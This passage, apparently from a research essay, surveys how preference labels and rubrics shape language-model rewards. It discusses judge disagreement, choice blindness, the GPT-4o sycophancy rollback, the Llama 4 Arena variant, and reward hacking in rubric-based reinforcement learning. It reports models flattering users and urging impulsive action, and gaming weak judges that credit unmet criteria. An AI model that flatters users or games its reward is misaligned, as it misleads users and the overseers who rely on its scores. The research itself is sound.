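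More detailed rules don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models check 5,000 answers against the Model Spec, OpenAI's long public document on how its models should behave. Any two of the models agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the answers. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 judged that the answer complied because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. The researchers designed their prompts to force hard trade-offs, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher.

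*Autorubric* (2026) found similar agreement when the criteria were specific. Two LLM judges checked reports by three AI research tools against 931 criteria and agreed on 75% to 83% of verdicts, depending on the tool. They agreed most about the clearly weakest tool and least about the best one. If preference judgments work the same way, LLM judges may disagree most about close pairs, where a developer most needs an explanation.

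### Borrowing from the law

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that no list of rules can remove this problem, because someone still has to interpret a general principle in each new case. That may be true, but developers care about how much disagreement remains. Courts and legislatures face the same difficulty and have found ways to reduce it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests two of these methods on language models.

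Five open models judged whether chatbot answers complied with 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the cases.

One remedy is to keep the rule and give every model an instruction for interpreting it. American judges interpret laws using maxims called canons of construction, and broader theories about whether to follow a law's literal text or its purpose. He, Nadeem and colleagues turned these into 12 instructions and tested each on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 real conversations. Disagreement among the models was highest, or nearly highest, when they had no instruction. Many of the instructions helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with a rule about wanting what is best for humanity.

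The other remedy is to rewrite the rule, as a legislature or agency might. The researchers gave one model the 12 instructions in turn to get 12 readings of each rule. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for ones on which the readings agreed more. They measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of readings that reach verdict y. With two possible verdicts and base-2 logarithms, D is 0 if all 12 readings agree, 0.41 if one differs from the rest and 1 if they split evenly. The table summarizes the five rules and their average disagreement on the 5,000 conversations.

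| Original: the answer must… | Revised: the answer must… | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect privacy, property and other rights | not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
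| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large reductions, but three of the five revisions turn a duty into a prohibition. For example, a soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, so readers could disagree about whether it meets the original rule, but almost any recipe meets the revised one. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change of meaning in these revisions. But a rule that nearly every answer satisfies would rarely help anyone choose between two answers, so some of the reduction in disagreement would come from the rule applying to fewer choices.

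All 12 readings in the rewriting experiment also came from a single model, so the experiment doesn't show that different models would agree on the new wording. Both experiments tested one rule at a time, which leaves out the conflicts between rules that most concern Clifford and colleagues. The law has methods for resolving those too, which He, Nadeem and colleagues describe but did not test. Some laws outrank others, and courts follow earlier decisions. A constitution could likewise state explicitly which rules take priority, or include examples of conflicts someone has already decided.

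Any such change needs testing on actual answers. When Qian and colleagues only asked a language model to write criteria that different judges would apply consistently, the variance between two judges' scores fell only from 0.275 to 0.273. When they chose criteria based on how they worked on six sample answers per prompt, the variance fell to 0.251, but 18% of the chosen criteria no longer fitted the task. When they screened out unsuitable criteria before choosing, the variance was 0.263.

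Rules that different executors and models apply alike to new data would settle the dispute. To test a constitution, a researcher could fix its wording and give it to several models that had no part in writing it. Each model would act as a judge and also cast separate votes, which the researcher would count by majority and by priority. Ideally, two models would agree about as often as one model agrees with itself, including on pairs where the principles conflict.

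Agreement between executors would not be enough by itself. They would all apply "choose the answer with more words" in the same way, but that rule leaves most choices unexplained. The judges would also have to reproduce more of the new labels with the constitution than without it. ICAI+ has increased agreement between executors, but the models still interpret many of its principles differently.

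## Whether a feature that predicts a choice is its cause

Even if every model applied a constitution in the same way and it reproduced most of the labels, its rules might not be the reasons the annotators had. Findeis and colleagues concede that they can't check whether annotators used the principles their algorithm finds, and their program shows a warning about this with every constitution. Movva and colleagues likewise can't be sure that the features they identify affect anyone's choice. Yet both groups describe their results as preferences, and a developer who reads that Arena's voters prefer Markdown will probably take this to mean that people like Markdown.

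### Different explanations of the same labels

Very different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Findeis and colleagues expect it to apply to constitutions. For example, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini wrote different lists for PRISM that were about equally accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to believe one list over the other. More labels of the same kind may not help to choose between them if the answers that satisfy one list usually satisfy the other.

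People can abuse this ambiguity, especially when the labels come from a particular group. Suppose annotators from one region mostly choose the shorter answer. The explanations "they value concise writing" and "they can't be bothered to read" predict the same choices, and someone with a grudge against the region could publish the second. Findeis and colleagues warn against this kind of cherry-picking.

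### Why answers about sustainability lost

In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that answers emphasizing environmental sustainability won only about one contest in three, a win rate 34 points lower than that of answers of the same length that didn't. When the researchers read the pairs, the topic seemed irrelevant to what users had asked. For example, one user wanted ideas for elegant outfits for a formal event. The winning answer suggested a black tuxedo with a white shirt and bow tie, while the losing one recommended renting or thrift shopping to be eco-friendly. Opposition to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning.

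Other results from the same dataset support this reading. Answers that emphasized community ties, technology or money also lost, by 20, 19 and 14 points respectively, and few people are likely to oppose all three. The model that wrote the answers was instructed to represent diverse values, which probably led it to add themes that nobody had asked for. One annotator praised an answer about a restaurant in Barcelona for mentioning local and sustainable ingredients.

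Irrelevance is probably not the whole explanation, though. The effect of sustainability varied with annotators' politics and country by more than chance would explain. We wouldn't expect this variation if everyone rejected the topic only because it was irrelevant, unless the groups also asked different kinds of questions. The bell-curve calculation used earlier for lists suggests that about one annotator in ten favored answers that mention sustainability. Irrelevance also doesn't explain one of the published examples well. The user asked what was driving the growth of remote work, and the losing answer named environmental concerns, which are at least a possible factor.

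Annotators may also have felt lectured. One of the strongest preferences in the dataset was for practical suggestions that didn't turn the question into an ethical or political one. WIMHF fits each feature separately, so its results can't show whether people objected to the topic, its irrelevance or the lecturing.

Sometimes a feature predicts a choice because it comes with extra words. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that people choosing between two answers tend to favor the one that uses "rather than", even when the analysis controls for the answers' length. The researchers also gave four reward models single sentences with and without a "rather than" clause. All four scored the sentences higher with the clause, but a different clause of the same length produced most of the same gain. If people are similar, much of their apparent preference for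 "rather than" is a preference for a little more detail.

### What annotators say about their choices

Asking people why they chose an answer may not decide between such explanations, because people can be wrong about their own reasons. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave position as a reason. In a 2005 study of what psychologists call choice blindness, Petter Johansson and colleagues had people choose between faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and many explained in detail a choice they had never made.

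Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on preference annotation. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF. For half of the pairs, a second page showed the chosen answer alone and asked the participant to justify the choice. On four of these pages per person, the rejected answer appeared instead, under a heading that said the participant had selected it. Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

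In one case, a participant compared two answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one about the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

It would be wrong to infer that people invented their reasons in the other 91% of swaps. Here is how Wu sorted the justifications, using language models and a manual check:

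| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the answer they had rejected | 42 | 21.0% |
| Was too vague to match to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

Participants clearly defended the wrong answer in about a fifth of the swaps. In a third of the swaps, they apparently remembered what they had liked and either didn't notice the swap or didn't bother to object. Many of the choices may also have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time. People might defend a strong preference more reliably.

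The experiment shows that people can give a fluent reason for a choice they didn't make. When people didn't notice the swap, their justifications were no different from ordinary ones in length or timing, so a developer couldn't use those measures to filter them out. But the experiment doesn't show that people's reasons are wrong when nobody has swapped the answers.

A stated reason can also be a result of the choice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked annotators to mark specific faults in answers, some of which a model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked these as less relevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts without regard to the prompt. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and then find faults to match. An annotator who writes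 "I rejected it because it was inaccurate" may have decided it was inaccurate after disliking it for some other reason.

People's general statements about their own taste are no more reliable. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had improved, especially for clarity, although they generally expressed negative attitudes toward such writing.

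Movva and colleagues used annotators' explanations more modestly, to check the features that WIMHF had found without seeing those explanations. They took 5,000 choices with written explanations from Community Alignment and had GPT-5 judge whether each explanation mentioned any of the four features most active for that pair. GPT-5 found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. (The paper's chart caption gives 59.9% and 33.7%.) For example, one annotator chose a bike route because "the list format" made it easier to follow, and the active feature was for lists.

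The 27-point gap is good evidence that WIMHF's features describe differences people notice, but weak evidence that those differences decided the choice. GPT-5 was told to ignore direction, so if someone praised an answer for discussing AI, this would count as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". And since the two answers differ on any active feature, almost any accurate comparison of them has a good chance of mentioning it. A stricter test would compare active features that predict choices with equally active ones that don't, such as the feature for budget-friendly advice. If annotators mentioned both kinds equally often, their explanations would only be describing how the answers differ.

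### Changing an answer and asking people

Researchers can change one thing about an answer and see whether people's judgments change, instead of asking for reasons. The first such experiments with chatbots were fairly crude. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, with different lengths and planted mistakes, and edited the results by hand. Some of the major factual errors were absurd, such as an answer about stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. They collected 5,280 comparisons from 377 crowd workers and had 20 experts judge 200 of them. The table shows some of the Elo ratings, which use the same 400-point scale as Arena's.

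| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

Among crowd workers, halving a correct answer's length lowered its rating by 121 points, while adding major errors lowered it by 66. By these ratings, a long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one 58% of the time. Among experts, the drops were 133 and 270 points, and the short correct answer would win 69% of the time. A 50-word answer also contains less information, so the crowd workers' ratings don't show that they liked length for its own sake.

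To study assertiveness, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and had separate groups of people rate the quality, errors and assertiveness of 1,500 outputs. The researchers also checked a subset for errors themselves. Crowd workers missed more factual errors when the answer was assertive. This finding is more useful than the correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and rated quality, which the researchers say could arise because good answers seem assertive.

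But the instructions changed more than tone. Models refused 24% of requests when told to be cautious, up from 3.5% without an instruction. Even after the researchers removed the refusals, the cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effect of being assigned one chatbot instead of another, such as a cautious one instead of an assertive one, from the effect of a single feature, such as hedging. Random assignment is enough to estimate the effect of the chatbot, but it gives the effect of the feature only if the two chatbots don't differ in any other way that affects the outcome.

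Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to isolating a feature. They used RATE's double rewrite, which earlier researchers had applied to reward models, to make pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each attribute, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

The preference for lists is not just a by-product of better content in answers that happen to use them. In 2,500 pairs from a popular training dataset, annotators had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one was structured. In the edited pairs, the preference models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, and reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs, so people must usually have preferred the list version too. Across all five attributes, however, the average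 correlation with people's choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a reward model. The rewrites deliberately exaggerated each attribute, so people might still like milder versions.

When the two versions differed in flattery, people chose each about half the time. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so this doesn't rule out a modest preference either way. The researchers had generated the prompts, such as one calling modern art lazy, so the annotators were judging replies to someone else's opinion. People may react differently when the opinion is their own.

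*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 people, who each had short conversations with three unlabelled AIs in random order. One AI had instructions to affirm the user's views, one to stay neutral and one to challenge them. All three had the same instructions on tone and formatting. When asked which AI they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of people picked the affirming one, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

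Those who picked it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Another study by the same researchers supports these reasons, which the choice-blindness results might lead us to doubt. The researchers randomly assigned 391 people to discuss a personal situation with either the affirming or the neutral AI. The affirming AI got higher ratings for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for validation (by 0.73), but not clearly for information and advice (0.07). These ratings showed the same pattern even though the people giving them had no choice between AIs to justify.

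Other recent experiments suggest that the effect depends on the amount of flattery and on what people are rating, so "people prefer flattery" is too simple even as a summary of experiments. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), flattery raised the rated quality of responses by 0.375 points and made people trust the AI more. Users in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) rated an objective AI lower on respect than flattering ones or the ordinary version, which was already rather flattering. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people rate replies ranging from critical to extremely flattering. The participants found the critical replies least warm, but didn't consistently rate stronger validation as better.

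### When a correlation is enough

Findeis and colleagues reply that a bad principle that matches the labels is a concern even if no annotator meant to follow it. For example, some of their constitutions for AlpacaEval favored redundant answers. Probably no annotator consciously wanted redundancy, but a reward model learns only from the answers and labels, not from the annotators' intentions. Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause the choices. A reward model trained on Community Alignment could learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even when a user asks how to cut a household's emissions.

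This is a good argument for auditing training data with features or principles. A correlation is enough to warn the auditor about what a model could pick up, but it doesn't show what the model will pick up. Wu trained reward models on data with half the labels swapped at random, so the labels carried no information about preferences. An audit of those labels would have found no preference for length, yet the models' scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with answer length.

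A correlation is not enough to establish what people value or to predict their choices in new situations. The labels in Community Alignment fit two explanations, that annotators disliked the topic of sustainability or that they disliked irrelevant advice. If they disliked the topic, a chatbot that never mentions sustainability would suit them everywhere. If the problem was irrelevance, that chatbot would suit the prompts in the dataset but fail anyone who wants to live more sustainably. A developer deciding whether to build such a chatbot needs to know which explanation is right.

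### What would settle a causal claim

A researcher could test the two explanations by writing down what each predicts and then adding two sentences to randomly chosen answers. If irrelevance is the problem, answers with added sentences about sustainability should get fewer votes when the user asks about formal wear, but not when the user asks for eco-friendly furniture. Adding sentences on another irrelevant topic to the formal wear answers should lose about as many votes. If annotators oppose sustainability as a topic, the sentences about it should lose votes with both prompts. The researcher would show the answers to people who don't know what the study is about.

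Researchers need to record their predictions before the votes come in, because the Rashomon effect applies to experiments too. Someone who has already seen the results can usually find an explanation that fits them. The study also needs roughly 800 independent votes to have an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of 55%.

LLM judges can't replace people here, even though they would be cheaper. Hou and colleagues found that researchers tended to reject answers with more citations, while LLM judges had no such strong tendency. The team then corrupted the reference lists of some answers, for instance by shuffling the words in titles, and measured the effect on the LLM judges. Even a clear result from that experiment would not explain the researchers' choices.

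To test several features together, a researcher could borrow the conjoint experiment from political science. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes it as an experiment in which people choose between profiles, such as political candidates, whose attributes the researcher has set at random. For chatbot answers, the researcher could independently randomize whether each answer has a caveat, a list and a friendly tone, so that none of these features tends to accompany another. Text is harder to control than a table of attributes, so the researcher would have to check that adding the caveat didn't also change the tone.

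Even an edit that changes only one feature of an answer can change what readers believe about the rest of it. In *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026) point out that people may infer one attribute from another, as when voters guess a candidate's party from other details. They propose a further experiment to measure such inferences. Readers might take a caveat as a sign that the whole answer is accurate, and adding one would then win votes even from people who don't care about caveats. A developer deciding whether to include caveats needs only the total effect on votes. Anyone who claims that people value caveats would also have to show how much of that effect comes from the impression of accuracy.

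## Whether readable explanations help developers

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't identify the exact cause of people's choices. A list of features with some wrong entries still helps if it leads a developer to read the answers that need checking before a release, or to correct bad labels before training. The evidence for this comes from what developers did, or could have done, with such explanations.

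### Two models that people seemed to like

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

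OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new model and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

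OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, and this update also added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A readable explanation alone might not have prevented this, because OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Nobody had turned that rule into a test that could delay a launch, and OpenAI gave favorable numbers more weight than the testers' vague concern. A measured rise in flattery might have been harder to set aside. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over such concerns even when A/B tests look good.

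The other case began a few weeks earlier, on 5 April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Around the same time, Meta entered a different version on Chatbot Arena under the name Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users who tried the public version noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the site. Chatbot Arena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the leaderboard and changed its rules.

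The experimental version's rank may have summarized its votes fairly, but developers could not download that version. They also could not tell from its rank how the public version differed.

### What separated the two versions of Llama 4

Findeis and colleagues used *Feedback Forensics* and the published battles to measure the difference. They gave the public version the same prompts and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge which answer in each pair showed more of each of 40 traits. They calculated each trait's strength, which here is the share of pairs in which the Arena version showed more of the trait minus the share in which the public version did.

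| The Arena version's answer… | Strength |
|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.97 |
| uses more bold and italics | 0.96 |
| has a more enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| uses more personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| follows the requested output format more strictly | −0.14 |
| uses more formal language | −0.37 |
| is more concise | −0.75 |

A strength of 0.97 means that Gemini judged the Arena version more verbose in at least 97% of pairs. In ordinary Arena votes, verbosity and structured formatting were the two traits most strongly associated with winning, so the table suggests why the experimental version did well. It doesn't prove this, because the analysis didn't estimate how many votes each trait added. A company choosing a model for its help desk could still see from the table that the two versions write very differently.

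Gemini's labels matched human labels about as often as two people's labels matched each other. Two of the researchers labelled 101 Arena response pairs for ten traits without seeing Gemini's labels. When both the researchers and Gemini marked a trait as applicable, they chose the same answer 88% of the time on average, the same rate as between the two researchers. On whether a trait applied at all, Gemini matched the researchers 80% of the time, and the researchers matched each other 82% of the time.

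Gemini did worse on factual correctness than these averages suggest. It matched the human choice only 64% of the time on that trait, compared with 95% for verbosity. Guessing would give 50%, and the two people agreed with each other on factual correctness 90% of the time. A developer can therefore rely on the toolkit much more for style than for accuracy. The ten traits also don't include bold text, enthusiasm, engagement or pronouns, so the human check directly supports only some of the results for Llama 4.

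In a separate comparison of ten models with GPT-4o, the researchers replaced Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. The two judges agreed on the direction of 95.5% of the results that were statistically significant for both. But the size of a result could change a lot. The strength of casual language in GPT-5.1-Chat was 0.03 with Gemini as the judge and 0.63 with Claude. Findeis and colleagues recommend confirming any difference between model families with a second judge. The gaps between the two Llama versions are probably too large for a change of judge to reverse.

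Developers can also use such measurements to track a trait from one release to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented the user's question much more than GPT-4o did, with a strength of 0.55, while Gemini 3 Pro was about level with GPT-4o, at −0.03. Such a comparison could have given OpenAI's testers a number to support their unease. But the toolkit's standard list benefits from hindsight, since it cites OpenAI's account of the failed update as its reference for two traits, complimenting the user's question and agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong. The toolkit can also search for new traits automatically, which would matter more for the next unexpected problem.

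The same method can help a developer decide who should label the data. In MultiPref, a dataset in which different kinds of annotators judged the same 10,000 response pairs, the strength of verbosity was 0.30 to 0.32 for human experts, 0.37 for other people and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. The strength of bold and italic text was 0.15 to 0.16 for experts and 0.21 for GPT-4-Turbo. These differences give a developer worried about long, heavily formatted answers a reason to pay for experts.

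### Tracing a habit to its reward

OpenAI used an audit of this general kind to fix its models' overuse of the word "goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word, mostly in metaphors, rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The overuse became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and the company found that it was concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of the word.

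The company then compared, for each task, the rewards of training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those of answers that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for answers that mentioned the creatures. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words.

This is only a correlation, since answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. But it was enough to identify which of many reward signals to remove.

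OpenAI also began the audit late, and only because users complained about the model's manner and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked colleagues to check for them. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the source, and it developed the same habit although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning creatures to its coding tool's prompt. A readable account of what each reward favored could have prevented this trouble if someone had produced it before training, when nobody had a reason to look for mentions of creatures.

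### Overruling the voters

Movva and colleagues give the clearest example of using an automatically discovered feature to improve a model. They picked the Arena pairs in which their refusal feature was most active. In these pairs, voters had usually chosen an answer that complied with a toxic request over a refusal. They swapped the labels so that the refusal counted as the winner, then trained a small reward model on the corrected data.

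The researchers tested the reward model on RewardBench 2, where random guessing would score 25% on the safety questions. With the original labels, the model scored 8.9%, so training on the votes had led it to rate unsafe answers above safe ones. After the researchers flipped 1,000 labels, it scored 46.2%. Its accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

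This is a large improvement for a small intervention, although the corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The experiment also doesn't show that the developer needed an automatically discovered feature, because it compared the corrected labels only with uncorrected ones. Anyone who already cared about safety could have had a language model search the data for harmful answers that won. The feature would still help by alerting a developer who hadn't thought to look.

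Flipped labels also change the leaderboard. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. A 50-point gap between two models gives the higher-rated one an expected win rate of 57%, and a 112-point gap gives it 66%.

The voters' preference on these prompts was clear, and the researchers used their own judgment to override it. Most developers would probably agree with that for illegal requests, but they might disagree about sexual roleplay between adults, or about a refusal that some people find responsible and others find prudish. A readable feature lets a developer see the preference and decide whether to correct it, but someone who wanted a less cautious model could use the same feature to flip labels the other way. After such a correction,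 the leaderboard no longer ranks models by what voters preferred, so its publisher should state which votes it changed and why.

Movva and colleagues also asked three outside machine learning researchers to rate the 47 features that predicted preferences in five datasets. The raters found all 47 interpretable and 41 of them helpful. These ratings are encouraging, but they don't show that the features help people make better decisions.

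### From written rules to rewards

Even when labels are corrected, the reward model must still learn its own standard from them. Some developers instead use written rules to produce the training signal. Constitutional AI is the best-known early example, but its principles guide a language model's revisions and choices and do not directly set an answer's reward.

*AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) describes two other early systems that used rules more directly in the reward. For DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, researchers wrote rules of behavior and asked people to mark violations. They then trained a reward model on these marks, and using it alongside an ordinary reward model reduced the number of violations. OpenAI's rule-based rewards for safety broke each policy into simple statements that are either true or false of an answer, and a linear model combined the results into a reward. The statements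 were readable, but fitting the model determined how much each one counted.

A rubric extends this idea by giving each prompt its own criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking a mathematics answer against the correct result is a special case, a rubric with a single criterion. For open questions a rubric has several criteria, each with a weight. Let g_k be 1 if an LLM judge decides that criterion k holds for an answer and 0 if it doesn't. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) use in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, desirable properties have positive weights, faults have negative ones, and the reward is

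R = [Σ₊ w_k g_k + Σ₋ |w_k| (1 − g_k)] / Σ |w_k|

An answer earns points in the first sum for the desirable properties it has and in the second for the faults it avoids.

Suppose a rubric for a tax question gives 5 points for stating the income limit, 2 for including an example and 3 for avoiding wrong figures. Answer A states the limit and has no wrong figures, but it lacks an example, so its reward is (5 + 0 + 3) / 10 = 0.8. Answer B states the limit and includes an example but quotes a wrong figure, so its reward is (5 + 2 + 0) / 10 = 0.7. A developer can see that A won because avoiding the error was worth more than including an example, which an ordinary reward model wouldn't show.

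The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no answer key. It also reports that combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone.

### Rules extracted from preference labels

Wang and Xiong's AutoRule gets its rules from preference labels, much as Inverse Constitutional AI does. The researchers took 256 response pairs from UltraFeedback and told DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, which answer was better. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about why, extracted rules from that reasoning and merged the duplicates. Merging typically reduced the list to 1% or 2% of its original size. One resulting rule is to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous instead of making assumptions.

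During training, a smaller language model, the verifier, checks each new answer against all K rules. If s_i is 1 when the answer satisfies rule i and 0 when it doesn't, the rule score is the share of rules satisfied:

r_rules = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

The researchers rescale this share and add it to the score from an ordinary reward model, r_model:

r_total = (10 × r_rules − 7.5) + r_model − penalty

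The penalty grows as the language model drifts away from its starting point. The rules therefore supplement the reward model and don't replace it.

The factor of 10 can change which answer wins. Suppose there are 20 rules and both answers have equal penalties. The reward model scores answer A 0.3 higher than answer B, but B satisfies one more rule. Without rescaling, the extra rule adds 1/20 = 0.05 to B's score, so A wins by 0.25. With rescaling, it adds 0.5, so B wins by 0.2. The 7.5 doesn't affect the result here because it is subtracted from both scores.

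The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt by subtracting their average reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Wang and Xiong generated only two answers per prompt, so the result has the same size however far apart the two rewards are. The training signal therefore depends only on which answer has the higher reward. The factor of 10 helps determine which answer that is when the rules and the reward model rank the two differently.

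Wang and Xiong trained Llama-3-8B in several ways and compared its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None after the initial fine-tuning | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Reward model only | 15.1% | 16.1% |
| Reward model with a length penalty | 16.2% | 12.5% |
| Reward model with settings chosen to limit length | 16.8% | 16.8% |
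| Reward model plus extracted rules | 21.6% | 18.6% |

With length held fixed, the rules added 4.8 points to the best result without them. The gains on two other tests were smaller. On UltraFeedback, the win rate against the initial model rose from 76.1% to 77.2%. On MT-Bench, the average score rose from 7.68 to 7.85 out of 10.

The rules also seemed to make longer training less likely to hurt performance. When the researchers trained on the data twice, two of the three models without rules began to do worse on UltraFeedback, while the model with rules did not. Each check used only 128 examples.

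But the extracted rules don't account for all of the improvement. The researchers also told the verifier to count a rule as satisfied only if the answer was concise. Two variants that lacked this instruction, the rescaling, or both had length-controlled win rates of 16.5% and 14.5%, no better than the best result without rules. The paper's text and table describe the two variants differently, so it is unclear which change caused which drop. The variant that scored 16.5% had the highest raw win rate of all, 21.6%, probably because its answers were longer.

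The gain therefore depended on choices that Wang and Xiong made by hand. It might also have come partly from adding a second judge of any kind. Someone could test this by having the same verifier check rules unrelated to the preferences, while keeping the conciseness instruction. If most of the gain remained, the content of the rules would matter little.

### Meeting the criteria and missing the point

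A language model trained on a rubric learns to give answers that score highly with the judge applying it. Mahmoud and colleagues studied two ways this can go wrong. They trained a model on medical and scientific questions, and either GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, or GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger one, applied the rubrics. A panel of three leading models that had no part in the training checked the judge's decisions.

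The training judge can give credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. For example, it might accept an answer that gives only a drug's dose when the criterion also requires the main side effect. The researchers took the criteria that the training judge marked as newly satisfied and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% early in training to 65%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%, so a better judge reduces much of the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

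A developer who can't use a panel can estimate when its scores would peak from the probabilities the model in training assigns to its own answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability of those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria. In all four main training runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after that point, so it would not have shown the developer when to stop.

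The rubric can also omit something important, and a perfect judge wouldn't fix that. The three panel models compared answers from a model before and after training on medical questions with the stronger judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

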